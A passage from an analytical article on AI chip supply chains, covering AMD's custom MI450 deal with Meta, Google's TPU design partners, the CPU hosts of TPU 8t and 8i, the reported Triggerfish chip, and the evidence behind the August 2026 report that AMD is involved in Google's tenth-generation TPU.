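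AMD's managers answered similar concerns two weeks later. In AMD's *Barclays Annual Global Technology Conference* (2025), a transcript from 10 December, finance chief Jean Hu estimated that custom chips would make up 20% to 25% of a data-centre market worth $1 trillion, or $200 billion to $250 billion. Hu praised Google's work with Broadcom but said TPUs were still "very specific" in the workloads they support, while most customers wanted the flexibility of a programmable GPU. AMD sells programmable GPUs, so it had a reason to expect most of the market to want them.

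Matt Ramsay, AMD's head of investor relations, gave an example of this argument. A language model first reads the prompt and then generates the answer, and Nvidia had announced a chip for the first phase. Ramsay said AMD had studied the idea and decided to keep dividing the phases in software, because the balance between them was still changing too much to justify dedicated hardware. The same objection applies to a hybrid TPU, whose designers would have to choose the number of CPU cores per accelerator years before they knew how many reinforcement learning would need.

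But Ramsay said there were "a lot of semi-custom opportunities in between" standard GPUs and fully custom chips, and that AMD could serve them by changing some of the chiplets in a package. AMD made the MI430X this way, replacing the main compute chiplet in its AI design with one better suited to scientific calculations.

### The custom GPU for Meta

Two months later AMD announced a deal of this kind. On a conference call on 24 February, AMD (2026) said Meta was expected to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over five years, with the first gigawatt already committed. The first shipments, due in the second half of 2026, would use a custom GPU based on AMD's MI450 design.

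AMD expects more than $10 billion in revenue per gigawatt. AMD gave Meta the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares if Meta buys enough GPUs and AMD's share price rises far enough. An analyst on the call valued this at about $30 billion and asked why AMD had to offer it if the product was so good. Chief executive Lisa Su replied that the deal would still add to AMD's earnings, and that working with Meta at this scale would improve AMD's software and future products.

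Su said that the two companies had started from Meta's most common future workloads and worked back to a suitable combination of AMD's chiplets, boards and systems. The changes to the silicon seem to be modest:

- Hu said that the chip needs no additional tape-out, which is the step where a company sends a finished design to the factory. Presumably it uses dies that AMD was already making, in a different combination or configuration.
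- The extra development cost is "quite minimal", according to Hu, who described the chip as another variant of the MI450.
- Su estimated that at least 95% of the software work would also be useful to AMD's other customers.

This matters for a claim in the SemiAnalysis note, that a TPU would be AMD's first real project to build a custom AI ASIC. At first sight the Meta chip contradicts it, since it is a custom AI chip and came earlier. But Su told the call that AMD was "not doing full ASIC", which she said usually takes much longer. Comparing AMD's earlier projects with the reported TPU shows the difference:

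| Chip | Accelerator design | CPU cores in the package | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console processors | AMD's | Yes | One console maker per chip |
| MI300A | AMD's | Yes | Supercomputer centres and other buyers |
| Custom MI450 | AMD's, adapted to Meta's workloads | No, the racks have separate EPYC processors | Meta |
| Reported hybrid TPU | Google's | Possibly | Google |

AMD designed the accelerator in each of its earlier projects. Turning another company's AI architecture into a chip would be new for AMD, so SemiAnalysis's claim is correct if AMD is doing that for Google. If AMD is only supplying a CPU die, the TPU would still be a custom ASIC, but AMD's role would be more like its work on console chips.

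### June and July 2026: selling CPUs for AI agents

By the summer of 2026, AMD's managers were talking more about CPUs than about custom accelerators. In November 2025, the company had forecast a $60 billion server CPU market in 2030. It later doubled that forecast to more than $120 billion, and explained the increase at a Bank of America conference on 2 June (AMD, 2026). Hu expected AI agents to account for over half of the total, mainly through the separate racks of CPU servers that AMD was already promoting.

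Host CPUs were a smaller but growing part of the forecast. Hu said that one host CPU had traditionally managed eight GPUs, and that the number of CPUs was rising. Ramsay added that various companies were about to launch accelerators of their own, and that they mostly asked AMD which CPU would keep those expensive chips busiest. These talks were already under way about ten weeks before the reports about Google. Ramsay was describing CPUs in the same server as the accelerator, though, and didn't mention putting CPU cores in the accelerator's package.

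AMD made the same case at Advancing AI, its product event in San Francisco on 23 July. It launched a new generation of EPYC processors for running agents, feeding data to accelerators, and general computing, and promised "the most agents per watt, per dollar and per rack". After the event, AMD (2026) published advice telling customers to work out how much CPU capacity their work needs before choosing GPUs for the model, which assumes that they can buy the two separately.

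The highlights in AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the press release for the event, cover AMD's own processors, GPUs, racks and robotics products, but no custom accelerator for a new customer. They name six partners, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but not Google. In the release, AMD also raised its estimate of its total market to about $2 trillion in 2030. If custom chips still made up 20% to 25% of the data-centre part, AMD's forecast for them had probably grown too, but the highlights give no new figure. AMD's executives also took investors' questions for 45 minutes that day in an audio-only webcast (AMD, 2026), so the press release is not a complete record of what they said about custom chips.

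## 2015 to July 2026: Google goes from one TPU design partner to several

Google began using TPUs in its data centres in 2015, and for about a decade Broadcom was its only design partner. By July 2026 the press was naming Broadcom, MediaTek, Marvell and Intel as partners. AMD wasn't among them, but Google had already begun dividing the work on a TPU among several companies, so adding another was a smaller step than it would have been two years earlier.

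### Broadcom's turnkey model

In a turnkey arrangement, the customer pays one price for a finished chip. Broadcom does the physical design for Google's architecture and adds its own circuits, especially the high-speed links between chips. It then orders the dies from TSMC, buys the HBM, arranges packaging and testing, and sells Google the finished chips. The companies haven't published exactly how they divide the work. Peddie, in *Ironwood chetyorka*, also credits Broadcom with the high-performance cores in Google's training chips, and Google with the overall design.

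Broadcom earns a margin on everything in the package, including parts it only buys and resells. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) puts its markup on HBM at 15% to 20%. The margin on the rest is probably larger. Broadcom's whole chip business had a gross margin of about 70% in the spring of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Broadcom's finance chief, Kirsten Spears, said on the call that TPUs and other custom chips have lower margins, but gave no figure.

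In *TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis article, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that Google paid Broadcom "a hefty margin". They estimated that an Ironwood still cost Google about 44% less to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, because Nvidia's margin is higher and covers the entire system.

The earlier example of a chip that costs $10,000 to make, including $4,000 for memory, shows what Google gains by buying the memory itself. Suppose Broadcom adds 20% to the cost of the memory and charges twice its cost for everything else. (The doubling is only an assumption.)

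| | Broadcom buys the memory | Google buys the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Google pays for memory | $4,800 | $4,000 |
| Google pays for everything else | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Total cost to Google | $16,800 | $16,000 |
| Broadcom's gross profit | $6,800 | $6,000 |
| Broadcom's gross margin | 40% | 50% |

Google saves $800 per chip, or about 5%, and would save $600 if the markup were 15%. On a million chips, that is $600 million to $800 million. The saving grows with the price of memory and the amount in each package, although passing on a more expensive part takes Broadcom little extra work. Broadcom earns less money without the memory, but its margin is higher.

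In exchange, Google takes on some of Broadcom's risks. It has to find HBM during a shortage, commit to buying it early, and bear the cost if the memory arrives but the dies don't. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said on the same call that the company had secured its supplies for 2026 and 2027 and was working on those for 2028 and 2029. Google would have to do similar planning itself.

### MediaTek and the input/output die

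Reports of a second partner, MediaTek, appeared in March 2025. PhoneArena's *Google to get surprising new partner* said that MediaTek's close relationship with TSMC would let it charge Google less per chip than Broadcom did, and that Google would also keep Broadcom. It also cited the research firm Omdia's estimate that Google had spent $6 billion to $9 billion on TPUs the previous year.

These early reports said MediaTek would work on the seventh generation, Ironwood. MediaTek's own schedule suggests it was the eighth, because its first AI accelerator was due to enter production in the fourth quarter of 2026, after Ironwood had gone on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy* also says MediaTek joined for the eighth generation, in December 2025. MediaTek may have contributed something smaller to Ironwood.

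According to Counterpoint, Google designs the compute die and MediaTek designs the input/output die. Google also buys the HBM, and Counterpoint's David Wu considers this the main reason for the arrangement. Google avoids a markup on the memory, and MediaTek is paid for a smaller part of the product.

MediaTek has confirmed little of this. On an earnings call on 30 April, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked whether MediaTek could do more than the input/output die in its next project. Chief executive Rick Tsai refused to discuss a customer's architecture, but said that MediaTek was adding more value in both silicon and packaging (MediaTek, 2026, transcript). On the next call, on 31 July, he said that MediaTek also coordinates the supply of parts such as memory (MediaTek, 2026, remarks). The division of labour may therefore be less clear than Counterpoint describes, although the two accounts are compatible,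 since MediaTek could arrange deliveries of memory that Google pays for.

MediaTek's price can be roughly estimated at $5,000 per chip. In April the company expected about $2 billion from AI chips in the fourth quarter, and Counterpoint expects about 400,000 of the chips to ship in 2026. Patel and colleagues valued 400,000 Ironwoods that Broadcom was to sell to the AI company Anthropic at about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. Those came in finished racks with a lot of other equipment, so the difference doesn't show whose engineering is cheaper. The lower figure is consistent with MediaTek selling only part of the chip, but it doesn't prove it.

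### Which company made which eighth-generation chip

When Google announced TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference in April 2026, the press already had two codenames, Sunfish and Zebrafish. Sources that link the codenames to companies agree that Sunfish is Broadcom's chip and Zebrafish is MediaTek's, but they disagree on which chip is the 8t.

Most press accounts say Broadcom made the 8t and MediaTek the 8i. Mujtaba's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips* reported this before the launch, citing the Taiwanese news group UDN. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) repeated it afterwards, and StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* also linked Sunfish to Broadcom and Zebrafish to MediaTek.

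Counterpoint instead says the 8t is Zebrafish and MediaTek is the partner. Analysts quoted by Taiwan's Commercial Times also linked MediaTek to the 8t, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek Reportedly Doubles 2026 AI ASIC Revenue Target to $2B* (2026).

On MediaTek's April call, Sunny Lin of UBS said the customer's announcement the week before suggested that MediaTek's chip was the one for training. Tsai didn't correct this, but replied that both chips could do the job and that "whether it's a T or I" was secondary. MediaTek has never named the customer, but the letters make it fairly obvious that it is Google.

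The memory provides a separate clue. BestHub's *Why Google's Split 8th-Gen TPU Could Out-Earn General-Purpose GPUs* gives Sunfish eight stacks of HBM and Zebrafish six. A twelve-layer stack of this type of memory, HBM3E, normally holds 36 GB. The specifications in heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* then work out as follows:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
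|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Number of 36 GB stacks | 6 | 8 |
| HBM bandwidth, in gigabytes a second | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| Bandwidth per stack | 1,088 | 1,075 |
| Codename with that number of stacks | Zebrafish | Sunfish |

The bandwidth per stack is almost the same for both chips, so the stack counts are probably right. If they are, the 8t is Zebrafish, which is MediaTek's chip.

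The die counts fit less well. BestHub gives Sunfish two compute dies and Zebrafish one, but the 8t has 25% more peak arithmetic power than the 8i. If Zebrafish is the 8t, its one die would have to outperform Sunfish's two. The 8i's larger on-chip memory takes up some of its silicon, but perhaps not enough to explain the difference. BestHub is also a weak source, and it calls Sunfish the 8t.

MediaTek more likely worked on the 8t and Broadcom on the 8i. The popular version may have begun as a guess, since early reports described Zebrafish as the cheaper chip, and inference chips are often cheaper than training chips.

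### April to June 2026: Broadcom stays and the list grows

Google kept Broadcom as a TPU partner. On 6 April, Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, disclosed two agreements. Under the first, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of TPUs. The second covers networking and other parts for Google's AI racks "through up to 2031". That date seems to apply only to this second agreement, although many news reports described a TPU contract until 2031. The filing contains no amounts and doesn't make Broadcom the exclusive supplier.

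Thirteen days later, The Information reported that Google was in talks with Marvell about two more chips. It cited two people with knowledge of the discussions. Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to Business Recorder's *Google in talks with Marvell to build new AI chips* (2026), and neither company immediately commented. The chips were:

- **A memory processing unit** to work alongside the TPU. The Decoder's *Google plans nearly two million new AI chips* says the two would divide AI tasks according to how much computing and memory each task needs. Google planned to make nearly two million of these units, and to finish the design as early as 2027.
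- **A new TPU for inference.** Marvell had relevant experience, having designed the first inference chip for the startup Groq, whose founder was one of the TPU's original engineers.

The Next Web's *Google is in talks with Marvell to build custom AI inference chips* (2026) reported that Google and Marvell had not yet signed a contract. OODA Loop's *Google is in talks with Marvell to build custom AI inference chips* predicted that Marvell would provide design services much as MediaTek does. Google and Marvell signed a deal in August.

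In June the press reported a third Marvell chip, this one for networking. Saleem (2026), in *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO's Trillion-Dollar Praise*, reported that Intel would manufacture it and that mass production would begin by the end of 2027. The evidence is thin, because Saleem relied on a post on X by a tipster quoting a firm called Funda AI.

The networking chip would accompany a TPU codenamed Humufish, which Counterpoint and Saleem call "v8e" and other sources count as the ninth generation. Saleem describes the same division of work that Counterpoint reported for Zebrafish, and adds that MediaTek would also do the physical design.

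Intel is also involved in Humufish, mainly as a packaging company. In April, Counterpoint reported that MediaTek had proposed using Intel's EMIB-T for this chip instead of TSMC's CoWoS. EMIB-T was still being qualified, and Counterpoint warned that low yields or a shortage of suitable package bases could delay the chip. By 10 June, Google had reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). James reported that TSMC's CoWoS lines were sold out through 2027 and that Intel was the only credible alternative.

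That booking is broadly consistent with Counterpoint's forecast that nearly 5 million chips involving MediaTek will ship in 2028, if most of them are Humufish. Investors were nervous about the booking, and on the April call an analyst asked whether MediaTek had a backup plan. Tsai said the company was investing in two packaging methods and had no doubt that both would give high yields.

On Broadcom's June call, an analyst asked whether the agreement with Google guaranteed a fixed amount or a share of the business. Tan said it was a very large commitment in dollars. He added that Broadcom would like to win every TPU design but expected "some diversity of sources" because demand was growing so fast.

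TrendForce later published a more dramatic version of Tan's remark. Its article *Marvell, AMD Reportedly Shake Up Google TPU Race*, citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News, said Broadcom had revealed that Google was "looking for other suppliers". Those words aren't in the transcript. Tan described what Broadcom expected and didn't say that Google had begun a search. The press had also been reporting on MediaTek's role for more than a year.

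The difference between a promised dollar amount and a promised share of spending is more important. Suppose Google spends $50 billion a year on TPUs and has promised Broadcom $40 billion, or 80%. If Google's spending doubled and the promise stayed the same, Broadcom would still be guaranteed $40 billion in sales, but that would be only 40% of the total, and Google could give the other $60 billion to other companies.

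### MediaTek's July targets

On 31 July, MediaTek forecast more than $2 billion in data-centre revenue for 2026. It estimated that the market for custom AI chips open to it would be worth $80 billion in 2027, and raised its target share from 10–15% to 15–20%. The new target would mean $12 billion to $16 billion in revenue from all customers. MediaTek's total revenue in the second quarter was about $4.8 billion, or roughly $19 billion a year at that rate, so custom AI chips could bring in more than half as much as the whole company does now. Its board also approved a budget of up to $5 billion to secure manufacturing capacity and pay for expansion.

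MediaTek's second accelerator, presumably Humufish, was on track for high-volume production in 2028. In April, MediaTek had said mass production would start at the end of 2027. The two dates are compatible because production takes time to build up. Taipei Times (2026) also reported that volume production with EMIB-T would begin in 2028.

Broadcom remained far larger. It expected more than $100 billion in AI chip revenue from several customers in its 2027 financial year. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice what Counterpoint expected from MediaTek's project in the whole year.

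### What several partners save and what they cost

Most of these sources give price as the reason. The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia* says MediaTek's eighth-generation chip costs 20% to 30% less. But BestHub uses the same figure to compare Zebrafish with Sunfish. Sunfish has more dies and memory, so Zebrafish's smaller size may account for much of the difference.

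Google can also use a second partner to bargain with the first. Patel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which OpenAI cut the cost of its Nvidia chips by about 30% before installing any TPUs, because it had a credible alternative.

Google has to weigh these savings against the cost of more engineering, because each additional type of chip needs its own physical design, testing and packaging. If that work cost $500 million and the new arrangement saved $700 per chip, Google would need to make about 714,000 chips to recover the money. MediaTek's 400,000 chips in 2026 wouldn't be enough, but the nearly 5 million forecast for 2028 would save about $3.5 billion, which would pay for several designs. A second partner would have been much harder to justify at Google's earlier volumes.

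The two chips also require extra software work. Besides their memory, the 8t and 8i differ in their networks and special-purpose units, so a program tuned for one may run poorly on the other. Tuning can make a large difference. Patel and colleagues mention a Google engineer who rewrote a routine for models that send each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks, and made it three to four times as fast on TPUs. Google would face much of this work even with a single design partner, because it comes from having two architectures. StorageReview notes that the two chips share a host platform and a data-centre network, which limits the extra work.

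While chips are scarce, capacity may be a stronger reason than price for Google to add design partners. Broadcom and MediaTek both depend on TSMC, so hiring MediaTek adds no factories, but MediaTek has its own allocation of wafers. An analyst on the April call suggested that weak phone sales would free some of these for AI chips in 2026. MediaTek's finance chief, David Ku, declined to say which customers would come first in a shortage. Intel's packaging addresses the shortage more directly by adding capacity outside TSMC.

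The last reason is specialised skill, and both Broadcom and MediaTek had discussed CPUs before the August report. On the June call, Tan said Broadcom's custom accelerators would become more expensive as customers began "embedding CPU cores" in them, but he did not name a customer. In April, an analyst asked whether MediaTek might make separate CPUs to direct the accelerators. Ku said it was possible and a team was looking into it, but accelerators would be the priority for the next two to three years.

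AMD already had CPU cores that it could put in a package, but nothing in these reports suggested that Google was looking for another company to supply them. The analysts quoted by Commercial Times expected Google to keep using Broadcom and MediaTek into the tenth generation. TweakTown's *Google taps MediaTek to build its next Triggerfish TPU chip* reported that MediaTek had also won the exclusive order for Triggerfish, a TPU due in 2027 with CPU cores in its package.

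## April to June 2026: Google's TPU designs gain more CPU capacity

On 22 April 2026 Google announced TPU 8t and TPU 8i, the first TPUs to use its own Arm-based Axion processors as hosts. Google said it had also doubled the number of hosts in each TPU 8i server. Two months later the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Google was planning Triggerfish, a ninth-generation TPU with an extra die that news sites soon called a "CPU tile". Google may therefore have been planning to add CPU capacity inside the TPU package before anyone reported that AMD was involved.

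### Two chips with different needs

TPU 8t is mainly for pre-training. Up to 9,600 of these chips work as one machine, and they mostly process existing data. Much of that data can bypass the host CPU, so the 8t relies less on the CPU.

Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google optimised TPU 8i for serving reasoning models and for post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes RL. Both involve generating text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so small delays add up. The 8i has 384 MB of on-chip memory, compared with the 8t's 128 MB, and Google chose that size to hold the KV caches of reasoning models. On the 8i's network, a message between any two of 1,024 chips crosses at most seven links, compared with up to 16 on a three-dimensional grid like the 8t's.

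These changes shorten the accelerator's part of a rollout, which makes any delay on the CPU side more noticeable.

In November 2026 Google Cloud still listed both chips as "coming soon". Google's own descriptions are therefore the main evidence about the new hosts.

### Counting hosts, processors and cores

According to Vahdat, Google "doubled the physical CPU hosts per server" for the 8i. ServeTheHome's *Google TPU 8i for Inference and TPU 8t for Training Announced* gives the new ratio as two TPUs per Axion, as does its article on a talk Google gave in August, *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*. Some accounts compare this with one Intel Xeon for every four Ironwood TPUs, which would mean the number of processors per TPU had doubled.

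Google's documentation suggests a smaller change. Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* lists Ironwood's host processor as Intel's Emerald Rapids, with 224 virtual CPUs for four TPUs. Each virtual CPU is one thread, and each Intel core runs two threads, so the four TPUs share 112 cores. The largest Emerald Rapids processor has 64 cores, so an Ironwood host must contain at least two processors, or one for every two TPUs, which is the same ratio as in the 8i.

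The confusion probably comes from the word "host". A host is a complete computer, which can have more than one processor. Ironwood has one host with two processors for each group of four TPUs, and the 8i probably has two hosts with one processor each. In that case, Google doubled the number of hosts, but the number of processors per TPU stayed the same.

The one-to-four ratio does fit Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU. Trillium's hosts used AMD's standard EPYC server processors, so AMD was supplying CPUs for TPU servers well before the reported project.

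The table compares four generations. The number of TPUs per processor in the first three rows is inferred from the core counts, and the cores and memory in the last row are estimates.

| TPU | Host processor | TPUs per processor | Cores per TPU | Host memory per TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5p | Intel Sapphire Rapids | 2 | 26 | 112 GB |
| Trillium (v6e) | AMD EPYC Genoa | 4 | 22.5 | 180 GB |
| Ironwood | Intel Emerald Rapids | 2 | 28 | 240 GB |
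| TPU 8i | Google Axion | 2 | Up to 48 | Up to 384 GB |

Google's announcements don't give the number of CPU cores in an 8i host. In *Arm Axion Heads Google's 8th-Gen TPUs as Cloud Pivots to Agentic AI*, James (2026) identifies the processor as the Axion version with Arm's Neoverse V2 cores. Google also rents out servers with this version, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the largest has 96 virtual CPUs. Neoverse V2 cores run one thread each, so 96 virtual CPUs means 96 physical cores. If each pair of 8i chips shares a 96-core processor, each TPU would have 48 cores, 71% more than in Ironwood. Tom's Hardware lists a smaller configuration with 72 cores, which would give each TPU 36, or 29% more than in Ironwood.

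The 8i is also a faster chip than Ironwood, so it may need more CPU work to keep it busy. heise online's figure for the peak speed of a full 8i installation at 8-bit precision works out to about 10.1 petaflops per chip, compared with 4.6 for Ironwood. CPU capacity has therefore fallen relative to peak arithmetic speed, from 6.1 cores per petaflop to at most 4.8. But memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model can generate output, and the 8i has only 17% more of it than Ironwood. Relative to memory bandwidth, CPU capacity rose by between 10% and 47%. This comparison is more relevant to rollouts, so the 8i probably has more CPU capacity for its work than Ironwood, but not twice as much.

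Ironwood's 28 cores per TPU would cover the average of 16 in the earlier coding example, but not the 30 needed at Xiaomi's rate of environment use. Forty-eight cores would cover both if the host ran nothing else. Neither host has the 512 GiB of memory per TPU that the sandboxes would reserve.

### What Google wanted the CPUs for

Gupta and Mugazambi say the reason for the new hosts was a bottleneck in preparing data. They say Axion has enough spare capacity for complex preprocessing and for orchestration (launching and coordinating work on the TPUs), so the TPUs spend less time idle. Google didn't say that the new hosts were for running sandboxes.

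Vahdat adds two reasons, isolation and energy efficiency. In the 8i's servers, each processor can reach its own memory faster than memory attached to another processor, an arrangement called NUMA (non-uniform memory access). Isolating a job on one processor and that processor's memory stops it from slowing down jobs elsewhere in the server. Google says it can improve energy efficiency further when it designs both the host and the accelerator.

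Google recommended other machines for tools and scoring. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026), published the same day, suggested a cheaper type of Axion server for running agents' tools, and new Intel and AMD servers for RL tasks such as calculating rewards and coordinating agents. Customers rent all of these servers separately from TPUs.

The April announcements are fairly weak evidence for a hybrid TPU. They show that Google thought slow hosts were holding its TPUs back, but Google addressed this with a better host in the same server. For RL environments, it chose separate CPU servers, an approach AMD was also promoting in 2026.

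Google can also run some environments without CPUs. Gupta and Mugazambi write that the new chips can train and serve world models such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3. A world model is a neural network that generates a simulated environment where AI agents can practise. Because it is a neural network, it runs on the TPU, as the games in DeepMind's earlier Anakin system did. This could reduce the need for CPUs in training robots or game-playing agents. It wouldn't help much with coding, where the agent needs the exact output of a real compiler or test program.

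### Google still buys x86 processors

Google also extended its partnership with Intel that spring, so the switch to Axion didn't mean it was giving up x86. Harold writes in *Intel and Google agree on strategic direction in silicon* that the agreement runs for several years and covers several generations of Xeon processors. Google already used Xeon 6 in two families of cloud servers, C4 and N4.

The two companies also agreed to keep developing custom infrastructure processing units (IPUs). These chips take over networking, storage and security tasks from the host CPU, which frees CPU capacity for other work without adding cores.

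Harold thinks Google gets some influence over future Xeons, while Intel keeps a product it can sell to everyone. This is a much smaller commitment than ordering a custom chip. Google could presumably have made a similar agreement with AMD if it only wanted a server processor that suited its needs better.

Google has practical reasons to keep both x86 and Arm processors. Many cloud customers have software compiled for x86, which doesn't run directly on Arm, and they don't want to rebuild it. Google also later returned to x86 for the 8tx TPU's hosts. So its use of Arm-based Axion CPUs for the 8t and 8i doesn't rule out x86 cores from AMD in a later TPU.

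### Kuo's report on Triggerfish

Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities who follows Asian electronics suppliers, described Triggerfish in a post on X on 22 June, though he wasn't certain of the codename. He expected Google to develop the chip from Humufish, the main ninth-generation TPU from MediaTek, and to give MediaTek the whole order. 凤凰网科技's *郭明錤：谷歌深化与联发科合作，开发升级版TPU押注AI智能体* (2026) covers the post in detail in Chinese.

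| | Humufish | Triggerfish |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory (SRAM) | Amount not reported | 2 to 3 times as much as Humufish |
| High-bandwidth memory | HBM4 | HBM4E, a newer version |
| Added die | None reported | A "simulation die" |
| Expected start of production | Second half of 2027 | Late 2027 |
| Expected orders | 4–5 million over its lifetime | 1–2 million more |
| Price | | About 30% above Humufish |

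At these prices, the Triggerfish order would bring in as much revenue as 1.3 million to 2.6 million Humufish chips. That would make it a substantial product rather than an experiment, though the estimate comes from one analyst. Digital Citizen's *Google Reportedly Plans TPUv9 Chip With MediaTek for Next-Generation AI Agents* notes that Google has not confirmed the chip.

Kuo wrote that Triggerfish would ease both the "memory wall", the time an accelerator spends waiting for data from memory, and the "CPU wall", the time it spends waiting for a CPU. The larger on-chip memory would ease the memory wall by keeping more of the data for RL and agents close to the matrix units, so the added die would probably ease the CPU wall.

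### A "simulation die" or a "CPU tile"

The Tech Outlook's English article *Google TPU v9 Triggerfish With MediaTek Tipped* also uses the term "simulation die", so the odd wording doesn't come from translating the Chinese. According to 凤凰网科技, Kuo thought the die might manage the TPU locally and switch it between training and inference, but would mainly be for RL and for running AI agents together.

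The term "CPU tile" seems to come from a different source, a FundaAI report that Mujtaba credits in *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 “Triggerfish”*. FundaAI was also behind the thinly sourced story about Marvell's networking chip. In Mujtaba's article, the tile handles switching between training and inference, which is one of the functions Kuo attributed to the simulation die. The two terms probably refer to the same part, although TweakTown lists them as separate parts of Triggerfish.

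That part probably contains CPU cores. Kuo's remark about the CPU wall and the word "simulation" both suggest this, because RL environments are often simulators and most simulators run on CPUs. FundaAI's wording also supports it, but the two accounts share so many details that FundaAI's may not be independent of Kuo's. None of these articles gives the number or type of cores, or says whether they could run an operating system.

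The number matters because the jobs Kuo listed need very different amounts of CPU. Managing a TPU means launching programs, loading weights and tracking what has finished. The host now does this over a PCIe cable, and a few small cores in the package could take over some of it. Running environments in the coding example would take about 23 full-sized cores per TPU and far more memory.

Kuo's emphasis on RL suggests the larger version, but a small controller could also handle the switching and management jobs. The design might also fall between the two, with enough cores for light environments such as simple games, calculators or short scoring programs. These need far less memory than a sandbox with a full code repository.

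TweakTown is also wrong to call Triggerfish the first Google TPU to handle both training and inference, because Google Cloud already recommends Ironwood for pre-training large models and for inference. Triggerfish might switch between the two faster than earlier TPUs. This would be useful in RL systems that generate rollouts and update the model on the same chips, since the chips have to load different programs and data at every switch.

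### October 2026: revisions to Humufish

Triggerfish is an extension of Humufish, so it depends on a chip that Google hadn't finished designing. In October, Liu (2026) wrote in *MediaTek's Google TPU v9 faces potential delay over glass substrate yields* that, according to market reports, a delay was possible because Google was revising the design.

EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reports that changes to one part of the chip, called Core A, required MediaTek to adjust its own "Core B" and input/output designs. The adjustments would delay MediaTek's work by about three weeks. Investors expected a first tape-out in January 2027, a production version in the second quarter, and shipments from the first quarter of 2028.

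The mention of a Core B suggests that MediaTek is doing more on this generation than the input/output die. EconoTimes doesn't explain what Core B is, and it could be part of the accelerator, so the mention isn't evidence of a CPU.

Mujtaba had reported that Humufish would enter mass production in the third quarter of 2027 and Triggerfish in the fourth. A three-week delay wouldn't by itself push shipments into 2028. Production could still begin in 2027 even if shipments slip to 2028, because an advanced chip takes months to make and package. If Triggerfish reuses the parts that Google is changing, it will probably be late too.

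Packaging is the other risk. An earlier post, *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*, discussed a report that Intel's method had reached a yield of 90%, meaning nine out of ten packages worked. The industry's yield for ordinary packaging is above 98%, and Kuo thought getting from 90% to 98% would be harder than reaching 90%. He also warned that the 90% figure came from technology tests, not mass production, and that some of Humufish's specifications weren't final.

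Producing 5 million working chips takes about 5.56 million packages at a 90% yield and 5.10 million at 98%, a difference of about 450,000 wasted packages. Each failed package can also ruin the dies and memory inside it. If Triggerfish uses the same packaging, its extra die and newer memory would make each failure cost more.

### What Triggerfish means for the AMD report

If Triggerfish has a CPU die and arrives roughly on schedule, it will be the first hybrid TPU, one generation before the chip that AMD is reportedly helping to design. That would mean Google was interested in the idea before AMD joined. This is consistent with the SemiAnalysis note, which, as tbreak quotes it, says that both Google and the companies that use its TPUs want CPU cores in the package for RL. The note presents AMD's CPU designs as a possible attraction for Google, not as the origin of the plan.

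AMD also wouldn't be the only company that could supply the cores. MediaTek would already have put CPU cores in a TPU package, and Google has designed its own CPU, Axion. Both companies would probably use cores based on Arm's designs.

AMD would have to offer something else, and it can supply x86 cores, which MediaTek can't, since Intel and AMD are the only major companies that make them. A hybrid TPU with x86 cores could run existing x86 sandboxes without anyone having to rebuild them. AMD has also already stacked CPU dies in a package with accelerators and HBM, in the MI300A. These advantages could matter if Google wanted to run whole environments beside the model, though they wouldn't matter much if it only wanted a few cores to manage the TPU.

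If Triggerfish's added die turns out to be only a small controller, the tenth-generation TPU, which AMD is reportedly helping to design, might be the first with enough CPU cores in its package to run RL environments there.

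## August 2026: what was reported about AMD, and on what evidence

The August 2026 articles about AMD and the tenth-generation TPU all seem to go back to four sentences that SemiAnalysis wrote for its paying clients. Tom's Hardware quoted them. In short, SemiAnalysis wrote that:

1. "market chatter" suggested Google was working with AMD on a TPU project in the v10 generation;
2. this would be AMD's first real involvement in a custom AI ASIC, although it already had a custom chip team;
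3. AMD has strong IP, especially in advanced packaging and SoIC;
4. AMD's CPU IP could also attract Google, because Google and its customers were "pushing for TPUs with on-package CPU cores" for RL.

SemiAnalysis stated the demand for CPU cores as a fact, but it attributed the claim that AMD was involved to chatter, meaning industry talk that it hadn't necessarily confirmed. It only suggested a connection between the two, writing that AMD's CPU designs "could" be a draw.

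SemiAnalysis did not write that AMD was working on a TPU with CPU cores in its package. AMD might be helping with a conventional TPU, while Google gets its CPU cores from MediaTek or uses its own. A hybrid TPU with AMD's cores is a sensible reading of the note, but it is correct only if both claims are true and concern the same chip.

### From a client note to the news

An X account called Sean posted the passage on Friday 14 August. X post IDs encode the time of posting, and the ID in a link Patrizio gives works out to about 1:06 p.m. in New York. In the investor newsletter Daily H.E.A.T., *the missing sentence* also describes a SemiAnalysis excerpt that circulated during Friday's trading.

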